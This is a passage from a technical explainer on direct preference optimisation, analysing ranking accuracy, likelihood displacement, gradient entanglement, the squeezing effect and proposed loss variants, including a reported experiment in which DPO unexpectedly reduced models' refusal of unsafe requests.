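SFT is the right choice when the available responses are better than what the model writes, or when the model does not yet produce the right kind of response at all. It raises the probability of the target relative to every alternative and needs no rejected responses. In the experiments of Pan and colleagues, where the preferred responses were better than the model's own, SFT achieved most of what DPO did. DPO has the advantage when no more good targets are available but people or models can still tell better responses from worse ones, and when the aim is to remove a specific fault. If a fault appears in only one response out of a hundred, SFT provides little training signal against it, while DPO can train against it directly by using responses that contain it as the rejected ones.

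Developers usually run SFT before DPO so that good responses already have a reasonable probability. DPO's optimum multiplies the reference probabilities, so a response that the reference model almost never generates needs an enormous factor before it appears in practice. The preference pairs also don't directly change the probability of a good response that is missing from the data. Pan and colleagues present a proof that this probability stays exactly the same during DPO, which is too strong for a softmax, where it can change because other probabilities do. Cai and colleagues also run SFT first, on a teacher's solutions, and then DPO on a separate set of problems.

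Running SFT again after DPO could undo part of DPO's effect, because nothing in the SFT loss preserves the margins. None of these studies tests the reversed order directly, but *Olmo 3* compares what can follow SFT. Its 7B model averaged 70.1 after SFT alone, 72.7 after SFT and DPO, 71.9 after SFT and reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, and 74.1 after SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

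## Whether mis-ordered pairs end up in the right order

Pair C in the earlier example had a positive margin, but the policy still gave the rejected response the higher probability and so ranked the pair wrongly. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin, and ranking accuracy is the share that the policy ranks correctly. One small gradient step on a pair is enough to make its margin positive, but changing its ranking may take thousands of steps.

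### What a flip costs

Let c = log π_ref(y_l|x) − log π_ref(y_w|x), the number of nats by which the rejected response's log-probability exceeds the preferred response's under the reference model. Under the policy, the preferred response's log-probability is higher by g − c, where g is the log-ratio gap, so the ranking flips when g passes c. At that point the margin is βc and the weight is σ(−βc). The last column of the table comes from setting m = βc in the growth law for an isolated pair, e^m + m − 1 = β²t.

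| c (nats) | β | Weight at the flip | Loss at the flip | Time t to the flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 115 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.076 | 0.079 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 839 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 88,000 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 15,000 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 10^−11 | 10^−11 | 3 × 10^11 |

With β = 0.5 and a reference that favours the rejected response by 20 nats, learning on the pair nearly stops long before the flip. Setting the derivative of t with respect to β to zero shows that the flip comes soonest at β = 2/c, where the weight at the flip is always 0.12. For c = 20, this gives β = 0.1, the usual default. Even with the best β, the time grows with the square of c. An adaptive optimiser largely removes the slowdown from a small β, so values below 2/c may do better.

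Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) state the same condition in terms of the loss in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. The policy ranks a pair correctly if and only if the pair's loss is at most −log σ(βc). A loss of 0.6 is low enough if the reference already ranked the pair correctly, but at β = 0.1 a pair with c = 20 needs a loss of at most about 0.13.

Large values of c are common. Yang and colleagues found that the reference's preference between the two responses had a standard deviation of 46.7 nats for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a version of UltraFeedback. If the values are roughly normal, the reference favours the rejected response by more than 20 nats in about 30% of pairs. Much of this spread probably comes from length, because every extra token lowers a response's log-probability. If each token lowers it by 1 nat on average, a preferred response that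 is 20 tokens longer starts with a log-probability 20 nats below that of the rejected response.

Even a policy that optimizes the objective can leave a pair mis-ordered. If a share α of people prefer y_w, the optimal margin is log(α/(1 − α)), and the optimal policy ranks the pair correctly only if α exceeds σ(βc). For c = 20, this threshold is 88% at β = 0.1 and 99.995% at β = 0.5.

### How often DPO flips a ranking

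Chen and colleagues used this formula for the optimum to estimate the ranking accuracy that perfect training would achieve, and compared it with the accuracy of four publicly available models on the Alpaca Farm validation set. They computed accuracy both from whole-response log-probabilities and from per-token averages. The ideal accuracy varies with β, so the table gives its median.

| Model | Accuracy, whole response | Ideal | Accuracy, per token | Ideal |
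|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The gaps range from 19 to 59 percentage points. The tuned models also stayed below 60% on most other common preference datasets, such as Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. However, the ideal is probably too high. When all raters of a pair agreed, the formula would require infinite odds, so Chen and colleagues used a share just below 1. That share flips almost any ranking, even though a few raters can agree by chance. The table also does not show how well DPO fits its own training pairs, because the comparisons come from a validation set and the developers of Gemma and Llama 2 Chat used reinforcement learning.

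Their training runs are more direct evidence. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's data, three times each, and tracked how each model ranked 1,000 training pairs. In the Pythia run they show in detail, the loss fell steadily, but when validation loss was lowest, the policy had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Most of the improvement came from larger margins on pairs that were already ranked correctly, and some correct rankings became wrong. Ranking accuracy rose substantially only after the model had begun to overfit. The pairs hardest to flip had much longer responses.

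A model with low ranking accuracy can still be good. It will almost never write either of two 200-token responses word for word, so which of them is more probable matters less than what the model learned from comparing them. Chen and colleagues compared ranking accuracy with win rate, the share of a model's own answers that a GPT-4 judge preferred to a baseline's. Both rose early in training, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. They do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality.

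Later results show that DPO can change rankings when the training data resembles the test data. Gopalan and colleagues paired correct with incorrect answers from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on 80% of the pairs. On the remaining 20%, DPO raised ranking accuracy by 57% relative to the starting model. Training on UltraFeedback instead raised it by only 8%. Short answers may help, since they make a large c less likely.

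Two methods from 2026 address the same weakness. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) calls it "premature satisfaction" when the weight falls because the reference disfavours the preferred response. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) adds a penalty on the response that the reference would produce by always choosing the most probable token. The penalty applies only while the policy ranks the pair wrongly, so it depends on the ranking, not the margin.

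### The reference as a negative target

Yang and colleagues interpret the problem geometrically. As β grows, the DPO loss divided by β approaches max(0, −g), which is zero once the policy favours y_w by more than the reference does. The reference's preference thus acts as a target. When the reference favours y_l by 20 nats, the target is −20, and a policy that still favours y_l by 19 nats has met it.

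The limit is correct but exaggerates the problem. Every pair starts training exactly at its target, so in the limit even a slight improvement would end learning on any pair, including those the reference ranks correctly. At ordinary values of β, the loss has no such cut-off. Yang and colleagues also describe wrongly ranked pairs as having small gradients when the reference misranks them by a large margin, but at the start of training their weight is 1/2, the same as for every other pair. The weight is small near the point where the order flips, but the growth law still predicts that the pair will reach the right order, though possibly very late.

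They accept the algebra of the substitution without the condition, mentioned earlier, that the RLHF optimum must rank every pair correctly. But they argue that DPO and RLHF have different optima when a pair violates this condition, because DPO pushes the policy towards y_w without limit, while the RLHF optimum can favour y_l.

Their proof starts from the RLHF optimum and raises its preference for y_w by 2ε nats on a pair that violates the condition. The DPO loss on that pair then falls by

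log( σ(Δr + 2βε) / σ(Δr) )

where Δr is the true reward difference. The reference policy does not appear in this expression. If Δr and 2βε are both 0.5, the loss falls by 0.161 whether the reference favours the rejected response by 20 nats or the preferred one by 20. If the argument worked, it would refute the equivalence for correctly ranked pairs as well.

The loss falls because the proof includes only records in which y_w won. In the earlier example, 622 of 1,000 people chose B over A. When the 378 who chose A are also included, raising the margin from its optimum of 0.5 to 1.0 increases the average loss from 0.663 to 0.691, whatever the reference model. With enough such data and a sufficiently flexible policy, DPO and RLHF have the same optimum. One-sided labels do drive DPO away from that optimum, but they do so on every pair, and they would also drive a separate reward model's scores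 apart without limit.

Yang and colleagues estimate that the RLHF optimum itself would rank 45.5% of the pairs in their data wrongly. They put the average reward difference at 0.02, or 0.20 nats after division by β = 0.1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a difference of 0.02 implies that people choose the preferred response only 50.5% of the time, so the rewards were probably on a different scale from the one the model requires. With a more realistic preference of 73%, the same normal approximation as before gives about 37% of pairs ranked wrongly.

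They also deliberately worsened the reference by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20% to 40% of the data. From these references, DPO reached length-adjusted win rates of 15.5 to 17.2 on AlpacaEval 2, while their own method, CPO, reached 24.3 to 27.6. CPO subtracts a positive amount from each pair's margin, which keeps the weight high for longer, and fewer pairs improved but stayed in the wrong order. But a bad reference is also a bad starting model, so DPO's low scores do not isolate the effect of the weight.

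A more specific test replaces every negative target with zero. The weight of a wrongly ranked pair then starts above 1/2 and falls to 1/2 exactly when the pair flips to the correct order. With the original reference, this version scored 23.9 and CPO scored 34.0, so most of CPO's advantage over it must come from something else, which remains unclear. The published margin is proportional to 1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x), which is about 10^60 for a response with a log-probability of −139. Used as published, this margin would fix every weight at 1, so the code presumably uses a different quantity, such as an average per token.

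### When the policy cannot fit every pair

Some pairs stay mis-ordered because no setting of the parameters can order all of them correctly. Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three responses and a single parameter θ:

π_θ = (e^θ, e^(−θ), 1) / (e^θ + e^(−θ) + 1)

Responses 1, 2 and 3 have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, respectively. Training starts at θ = 0, where all three have probability 1/3. Raising θ makes response 1 more probable than response 3, which is the correct order, but it also makes response 2, the best of the three, less probable than both.

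If nearly all the data compares responses 1 and 3, DPO fits that comparison. At β = 1, this gives θ = 1 and response probabilities of 0.665, 0.090 and 0.245. The average reward falls from 2.00 to 1.85. RLHF with an accurate reward model could not have lowered it. The rare pairs in which response 2 beat response 1 end with a margin of −2 and a weight of 0.88. They stay mis-ordered despite this high weight because the common pairs outnumber them and push θ in the opposite direction.

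The imbalance need not be extreme. At θ = 0, the gradient moves θ in the wrong direction if the number of comparisons of responses 1 and 3 is more than 2 times the number of comparisons of 1 and 2 plus 1.65 times the number of comparisons of 2 and 3. If the other two comparisons are equally common, this happens once comparisons of 1 and 3 make up 65% of the data. The labels in this example are accurate and unlimited, so neither cleaner labels nor more data of the same kind would help.

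Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy called AuxDPO, which gives each response an adjustable offset in the loss. The offset can absorb the part of the reward that the policy cannot express, and a penalty restricts it to changes that leave the RLHF solution unchanged. On held-out pairs from RewardBench 2, a collection of preferred and rejected responses, AuxDPO raised the ranking accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by 67% relative to the starting model, compared with 56% for DPO. After training on UltraFeedback, the gains were 32% for AuxDPO and 14% for DPO.

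A language model with billions of parameters can memorise far more pairs than the one-parameter policy. The example therefore probably applies less to the training pairs themselves than to the shared patterns a short training run can learn from them.

### Giving mis-ordered pairs less weight

If DPO rarely corrects its errors, the extra weight on them may be wasted. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, draw this conclusion and change the loss for one pair to

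−p^γ log p, with p = σ(m)

where γ is a constant that they set to 0.05. Differentiating with respect to m gives the weight

σ(−m) · p^γ · (1 + γ log p)

When γ = 0, this is DPO's weight. For a badly mis-ordered pair, p is close to zero, so both extra factors shrink. The name comes from focal loss, a computer vision method that uses the factor (1 − p)^γ to emphasise hard examples. Liu and colleagues also tried that version with γ = 1.

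| Margin m | DPO | FocalPO, p^0.05 | Hard pairs emphasised, (1 − p)^1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 1.04 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

They trained two models and compared them with DPO and with SimPO, the variant without a reference policy.

| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard |
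|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Instruct 8B, DPO | 47.5 | 48.2 | 33.1 |
| Llama-3-Instruct 8B, SimPO | 47.5 | 53.7 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3-Instruct 8B, FocalPO | 49.8 | 54.7 | 34.6 |
| Mistral-Base 7B, DPO | 18.6 | 20.6 | 16.4 |
| Mistral-Base 7B, SimPO | 21.4 | 21.5 | 17.0 |
| Mistral-Base 7B, FocalPO | 20.1 | 22.5 | 17.1 |

FocalPO beats DPO in every column. Emphasising hard pairs does worse than DPO, and Liu and colleagues take this as support for concentrating on pairs the model already orders correctly.

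The formula supports a weaker conclusion, that FocalPO gives mis-ordered pairs less weight than DPO does but still gives most of them more weight than correctly ordered pairs. Its weight is highest at a margin of about −2.3, which is a gap of −230 nats at the Mistral run's β of 0.01. Most margins in such a run probably stay between −1 and 1, where FocalPO's weights are 3% to 13% below DPO's. It would be surprising if such a small change added 6.5 points to a length-adjusted win rate. Some of the gain may be noise, since AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts and a win rate near 50% therefore has a standard error of almost 2 points. Differences in training may also have contributed. The two experiments are not symmetric, because the version that emphasises hard pairs has an exponent 20 times larger and changes the weights far more. At m = 2, it cuts the weight of learned pairs to a quarter of DPO's.

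Liu and colleagues also confuse the two meanings of order when they motivate FocalPO. They cite Chen and colleagues as showing that DPO fails to correct the implicit reward's mistakes from before training. But the implicit reward is zero for every response before training, so it makes no mistakes. Chen and colleagues studied pairs that the policy ranks wrongly, and FocalPO, like DPO, gives those pairs the same starting weight as all others.

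### Why a pair stays mis-ordered

A pair that still has a negative margin late in training may be mislabelled. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong, and a model orders 75% of new pairs correctly by their true preference. It will then disagree with 75% of the wrong labels and 25% of the right ones. Among the pairs that look mis-ordered, 25% have wrong labels, compared with 10% of the whole dataset. If the model orders 90% correctly, the share rises to 50%. As the model improves, a larger share of DPO's extra weight therefore goes to labelling errors. This assumes the model has not memorised the labels. The same conflict between right and wrong labels produces the resting point described earlier.

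*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied the pairs that are difficult for models. For each held-out pair, the researchers recorded the training step after which its margin stayed above 0.4. They did ten runs on different subsets of the data for each of four models, and the pairs crossed this threshold in much the same order each time. To measure difficulty with less computation, they trained models with DPO on one half of the data and computed the loss of each pair in the other half. A pair with a high loss on this measure is still mis-ordered by a trained model.

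Leaving out the difficult pairs helped all four models tested (7 to 9 billion parameters) on both datasets. On UltraFeedback, including these pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4%. Ordering the easy pairs from easiest to hardest, rather than randomly, made little difference. The resulting method, Selective DPO, trains on the easier half of UltraFeedback. It raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 9% to 16% over DPO.

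Gao and colleagues argue that most of these pairs are too hard for the model rather than mislabelled. When they flipped the labels of the hardest 40%, performance did not recover. This rules out only that most of those labels were wrong, because if 25% were wrong, flipping them all would leave 75% wrong. The harm was also greater on UltraFeedback, which is known to contain mislabelled pairs, than on a smaller and cleaner dataset.

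Their test with models of different sizes is better evidence for a limit on capacity. They trained Qwen 2.5 models on growing shares of the cleaner dataset, adding the easiest pairs first. Performance peaked at 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model and at 81% for the 14-billion one. Wrong labels should not become useful as a model grows, so at least some of the pairs between those two points seem to be correctly labelled but too subtle for the smaller model. The peaks come from parabolas fitted to scattered results, so their exact positions are uncertain.

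When the distinction between two responses is too subtle for a small model, the model may instead learn a chance difference in wording or the text of one particular answer. The weight makes this worse because it stays high until the model separates the two responses somehow.

### The case for the original weight

DPO's weight follows from maximum likelihood. Using a different function of the margin generally moves the modelled probability away from the share of people who prefer each response. For the pair on which 62.2% of people agreed, FocalPO settles at about 63.5%, and the bias is this small because γ is small. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and the policy can represent the true reward differences, no other weighting gives more precise estimates when there is a lot of data.

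The model also has the most to learn from hard pairs that are labelled correctly. A preference to which it gave a probability of 12% reveals an error, while one to which it gave 88% mostly confirms its prediction. Selective DPO discards these informative pairs along with the mislabelled ones, and the results for larger models suggest that this does more harm as capacity grows. It keeps the pairs that fit the general pattern of the data, so if most preferred responses are long, it may remove many pairs in which people rightly preferred the short one.

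New labels can distinguish a labelling error from an informative pair with the same margin, but raising or lowering the weight cannot. If new raters reverse the original choice, the label should be corrected. If they are evenly split, the pair carries little information at any weight. If they confirm the choice, it is worth trying a larger model or more examples of the same distinction.

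## When the preferred response loses probability

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two changes in log-probability, so it can fall while both responses become less probable. In pair A of the earlier table, the loss fell from 0.693 to 0.371, yet the policy became about seven times less likely to write the preferred response.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They define it as occurring when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses from their starting values. The lost probability must go to other responses, and the displacement is benign if these are as good as the preferred one and catastrophic if they are much worse. Displacement is a separate problem from wrong ranking, because the preferred response often remains more probable than the rejected one.

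### Shared parameters

Suppose each response is a single token and each token's logit is a separate adjustable number. As with the four cities earlier, a DPO step then changes only the logits of y_w and y_l, by +1 and −1 apart from the common factor. If p_w and p_l are the two probabilities, log p_w changes by

1 − p_w + p_l

which is never negative. A small step on such a pair therefore always raises the preferred response, and displacement has to come from parameters that affect several logits at once.

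Language models have many such parameters. At each position the network computes a hidden vector h. Every token k has an output vector W_k, and its logit is W_k · h, so any change to h changes all the logits at once. If h changes by a small vector D, the log-probability of token k changes by (W_k − W̄) · D, where W̄ is the average of the output vectors weighted by the tokens' probabilities. For DPO, D points along W_w − W_l, because W̄ cancels between the two responses.

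Take three tokens and train only h. The output vectors are No (1, 0), Never (2, 1) and Yes (−4, 0), with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so W̄ is (0.6, 0.1). If people prefer No to Never, h moves along (1, 0) − (2, 1) = (−1, −1), and the log-probabilities change at these rates per unit step:

- No: (0.4, −0.1) · (−1, −1) = −0.3
- Never: (1.4, 0.9) · (−1, −1) = −2.3
- Yes: (−4.6, −0.1) · (−1, −1) = +4.7

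Each unit step raises the log-probability of "No" by 2 nats relative to "Never", which lowers the loss, but both answers lose probability to "Yes". One can read the first coordinate as how negative an answer is. "Never" is more negative than "No", so preferring "No" to "Never" moves the model away from negative answers. The next table shows the same movement over larger distances.

| Units moved | No | Never | Yes | Loss at β = 0.1 | Pair weight |
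|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.673 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.644 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.598 | 0.45 |

After one unit the model answers Yes 95% of the time, although the loss has fallen steadily and the pair's margin is positive.

Training the output vectors as well would change the result. The probabilities in the example fix h at about (0.42, −2.49), which has a squared length of 6.4. If the output vectors learned at the same rate as h, they would add (1 − 0.8 + 0.1) × 6.4 = 1.9 to the rate for No, and the probability of No would rise. So shared parameters make displacement possible but do not guarantee it. In a real network, all the layers below determine h, so it may move much more than the output vectors do. LoRA training also usually leaves the output vectors frozen.

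The theory of Razin and colleagues has the same structure. They treat hidden vectors as directly trainable and find two terms that lower the probability of a one-token preferred response. One is the similarity between the output vectors of the preferred and rejected tokens, W_w · W_l. The other measures how far the remaining tokens' output vectors, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, point along W_w − W_l. In the example, these terms contribute −0.6 and −0.4, and the lengths of the output vectors contribute +0.7, which gives the −0.3 above. Tokens whose output vectors point most strongly along W_w − W_l gain the most probability. When W_w and W_l are similar, subtracting them removes most of what they share, so the remaining direction may have little to do with the preferred token's meaning.

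### Gradient entanglement

The same condition can be stated for any network and any length of response. Let a be the gradient of log π_θ(y_w|x) and b the gradient of log π_θ(y_l|x). Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, show that one small DPO step changes the log-probabilities by

y_w: ηβσ(−m) · ( ‖a‖² − a·b )

y_l: ηβσ(−m) · ( a·b − ‖b‖² )

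They call this dependence of each response on the other's gradient gradient entanglement. The log-ratio gap grows in proportion to ‖a − b‖², which is never negative, but the two responses can move in the same direction:

| Condition | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| a·b below both ‖a‖² and ‖b‖² | rises | falls |
| a·b between ‖a‖² and a larger ‖b‖² | falls | falls more |
| a·b between ‖b‖² and a larger ‖a‖² | rises more | rises |

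In the example with three tokens, ‖a‖² is 0.17, a·b is 0.47 and ‖b‖² is 2.77, so both responses lose probability. Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected response often has the larger gradient, so this is the common case. The opposite case, in which both gain probability, matters for safety because a harmful rejected response can become more probable even as the margin between the two responses grows.

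Pairs of similar responses are dangerous because they tend to have similar gradients. If b = a + δ, the preferred response's log-probability falls at a rate proportional to a·δ, while the gap grows at a rate proportional to ‖δ‖². When a·δ is positive, halving δ halves the first rate and quarters the second, so the preferred response loses twice as much log-probability for each nat the gap grows.

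One source of this similarity is text that the two responses share after the point where they differ. Suppose a shared later token has probability 0.9 after the preferred beginning and 0.7 after the rejected one. The preferred response pushes that token's logit up by 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and the rejected response pushes it down by 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. To the extent that the network treats the two contexts alike, the net push is −0.2. With only one alternative token, this lowers the shared token's log-probability after the preferred beginning by 0.04 per unit step. If, at the point of difference, the preferred token has probability 0.6 and the rejected token has probability 0.3, the preferred token's log-probability rises by 0.7 per unit step, so about 18 such shared tokens would cancel the gain.

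Yuan and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. DPO raised the log-probability of the correct answer when the answers were just "Positive." and "Negative." The log-probability fell when both answers continued with the word "sentiment", and fell further when they continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". The direction of this effect fits the theory, but the condition did not predict the falls, since in both longer versions a·b stayed below the level at which the preferred response should start to lose probability. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the small-step approximation may be too loose.

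Training on other pairs can also lower the probability of a preferred response. Razin and colleagues show this for one-token responses when the prompts' hidden vectors have a positive inner product, as they did for every two prompts they checked. Suppose No is the preferred response to the current prompt, and a pair on another prompt prefers Sure to Maybe. Training on that other pair lowers the probability of No whenever Sure is more probable than Maybe on the current prompt, even if the two pairs don't contradict each other.

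### Tests with single tokens

Earlier papers had attributed displacement to long responses, large datasets, limited model capacity or the SFT stage. To rule these out, Razin and colleagues trained on one prompt at a time with one-token answers. Each prompt asked whether the model would say a certain statement. After a short SFT stage, they ran 100 steps of DPO at β = 0.1, with ten prompts for each case, and discarded runs in which the loss rose at any step. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability between any two steps.

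| Model | Preferred, rejected | Largest fall | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes, No | 0.96 to 0.27 | variants of Yes |
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | variants of No, but also Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes, No | 0.99 to 0.77 | variants of Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | variants of No, but also Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 to 0.03 | variants of Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | variants of Sure, but also Maybe, No and Never |

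The preferred response can lose probability to the same word with different capitalization or a leading space, so a fall of 96 percentage points can leave the answer's meaning unchanged. Tokens with a different meaning gained probability only when the preferred and rejected answers were close in meaning. The preferred response's probability also fell sharply in models trained without the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage.

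These falls are less alarming over the whole run. In four of the six cases, the preferred token was on average still more probable after 100 steps than before training. Its probability rose steeply and then lost part of the gain, which does not count as displacement under the definition that compares the end with the start. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer No to Never, Yes had gained 0.40 by step 5, but by step 25 nearly all the probability had moved to "no" with a leading space. The experiment shows that a preferred token can lose probability, sometimes to its opposite, even with one prompt, one-token responses and a steadily falling loss, but it gives little evidence about how long this phase lasts.

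### A score for similar pairs

For responses of many tokens, the hidden vectors at every position matter. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden vectors over all positions of the preferred response, and H_l the same sum for the rejected one. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²

The score has the same form as a·b − ‖a‖², the quantity that determines whether the preferred response loses probability in the entanglement formulas, but it uses summed hidden vectors instead of gradients. In the exact expression, each inner product between two hidden vectors has its own coefficient, and the score sets them all to 1. Only about 69% of the coefficients were positive, so the score is a rough approximation that needs testing.

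Razin and colleagues ranked pairs from UltraFeedback by this similarity score and trained models separately on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The higher a group's score, the more log-probability its preferred responses lost, without exception. In the low-scoring groups, preferred responses gained log-probability. Two other measures of similarity, the edit distance between the texts and the inner product of the final hidden vectors, did not predict these changes. The score also predicted them on AlpacaFarm data and with the IPO loss.

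Part of this success may come from response length. Over 99% of the inner products between hidden vectors were positive for Llama-3-8B, so longer rejected responses raise the score. If all hidden vectors were the same unit vector, the score would be T_w(T_l − T_w), where T_w and T_l are the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses in tokens. A 100-token preferred response paired with a 200-token rejected one would score +10,000, and swapping the lengths would give −20,000. High-scoring pairs did tend to have longer rejected responses, so the difference in length would be a useful baseline. Razin and colleagues also define a version of the score that divides by the lengths, which they used in their safety experiment.

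### Training a model to refuse

That experiment gives the clearest case of catastrophic displacement. Razin and colleagues tried to train Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests more often, using 85% of 435 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test of refusal behaviour. Each model wrote two responses to each prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. A refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal, and a reward model chose between two responses of the same kind.

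Although no pair in the data had compliance as the preferred response and refusal as the rejected one, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell after one epoch of DPO, from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The rates on the held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

Both models already refused most of the requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. Such a pair resembles "No" and "Never". Training the models to separate two refusals lowered the probability of wording that the refusals largely shared, and that probability moved to compliant answers. Training on pairs of two non-refusals did similar harm. The refusal rate fell when Razin and colleagues trained on either kind of pair alone.

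Razin and colleagues tried five learning rates and used the largest that still lowered the loss over the epoch, which was 50 times the rate in their other experiments. A lower rate might have done less damage. But the loss went down, so someone who watched only the loss or the margin would have had no reason to stop. Logging the log-probability of the preferred responses separately would have shown the problem.

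They do not claim that displacement is usually catastrophic. Developers have used DPO successfully for general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is often benign there because many answers are acceptable. In mathematics, few answers are correct, so nearly any displacement is harmful. Several groups have found that DPO lowers scores on reasoning tests.

### The squeezing effect

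Ren and Sutherland offer another explanation, based only on the part of the update that lowers the rejected response's probability. Lowering a token's log-probability reverses an SFT step, so it raises the other tokens' logits in proportion to their probabilities, and the most probable one rises most. Ren calls this the squeezing effect and attributes it to badly applied gradient ascent.

The earlier example with cities shows this. Canberra is the preferred answer, and Perth, which the model rarely gives, is the rejected one. The last two columns list the changes in log-probability per unit step when the logits can move independently.

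| Token | Probability | Lowering Perth alone | Full DPO step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.30 | −0.14 | +0.72 |
| Sydney | 0.60 | +0.16 | −0.28 |
| Melbourne | 0.08 | −0.36 | −0.28 |
| Perth | 0.02 | −1.42 | −1.28 |

Pushing down Perth alone raises the probability only of Sydney, the model's most likely wrong answer, and even Canberra, the correct answer, loses probability. In the full DPO step, the upward push on Canberra more than offsets this loss. Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In the setting where Ren and Sutherland analysed squeezing, with one-token responses and a fixed hidden vector, the preferred response cannot lose probability. Squeezing therefore cannot be the whole explanation for why preferred responses lose probability.

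This effect may still matter for longer responses. Once two responses diverge, the later tokens of the rejected one occur in contexts that the preferred one never reaches. In those contexts, training lowers the probability of the rejected tokens without raising that of any preferred tokens, so probability can shift to tokens that were already likely. The proof does not cover this case.

Entanglement is a general identity, and it is compatible with the hidden-vector theory, which explains when a·b becomes large and which tokens gain probability. Under squeezing, different tokens would gain. In the example with No, Never and Yes, if each logit could change independently, lowering Never alone would raise No, the most probable token, whereas moving the hidden vector raises Yes.

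### How far the pair weight helps

For a single pair, the weight σ(−m) scales the changes in both log-probabilities equally, so it can slow displacement but cannot reverse it. It slows displacement only after the gap has grown. In the three-token example at β = 0.1, the probability of No had dropped from 80% to 5% when the gap reached 2 nats, and the weight was still 0.45. A larger β would not have helped much, since at β = 0.5 the weight at the same gap would be 0.27.

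The preferred response loses the most probability when the two responses in a pair are similar. The gap between them grows slowly, so the pair keeps a weight near 1/2 for longest, and the preferred response loses the most probability for each nat of gap. The extra weight on mis-ordered pairs makes this slightly worse, because a similar pair that other updates have pushed into the wrong order gets an even larger step.

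*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds a related weakness in models that process both images and text. It attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses that are already easy to tell apart from preferred ones, and argues that DPO's weight often fails to suppress their gradient even when the loss is small. This is unsurprising at the start of training, when the formula gives every pair a weight of 1/2, including pairs whose rejected response the model would never write.

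### Remedies

Removing pairs with similar responses addresses the cause the theory identifies. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. DPO on these pairs raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it, and raised it more than adding an SFT term did. Keeping up to 15% of pairs also worked, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. Computing the scores takes only one pass through the data.

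The comparison does not separate the effect of filtering from the effect of training for fewer updates. At a batch size of 32, one epoch on the full training set of about 370 pairs takes 12 updates, while one epoch on 5% of it, about 18 pairs, takes a single update. Fewer updates alone would limit the damage but would not explain why refusals became more common. Training on a random 5% would separate the two effects. Razin and colleagues also leave open whether filtering helps in general instruction following.

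The most common remedy is to add an SFT term, −λ log π_θ(y_w|x), to the loss. This adds λ‖a‖² to the rate at which the preferred response's log-probability changes, so the log-probability always rises if λ is large enough. On a Reddit summarisation dataset, Yuan and colleagues found that DPO lowered the log-probability of both responses, while three losses with an SFT term raised the log-probability of the preferred response. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues tuned λ for each model, and the SFT term prevented the fall in refusals.

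An SFT term can keep the preferred response from losing probability while the rejected response's probability still moves to a third response. In the three-token example at β = 0.1, DPO's initial push changes the log-probability of No at a rate of −0.015 and that of Yes at +0.235. An SFT term with λ = 0.1 adds +0.017 and −0.183. No now rises very slightly, but Yes still grows at the expense of Never. Yes falls only if λ is above about 0.13. The SFT term also keeps its strength as the pair weight shrinks, so late in training the model mostly imitates the preferred responses. Experiments by Geng and colleagues showed that this is useful when those responses are better than the model's own and harmful when they are worse.

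DPOP, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, avoids this constant pull. It subtracts from the margin the penalty

λ max( 0, log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_w|x) )

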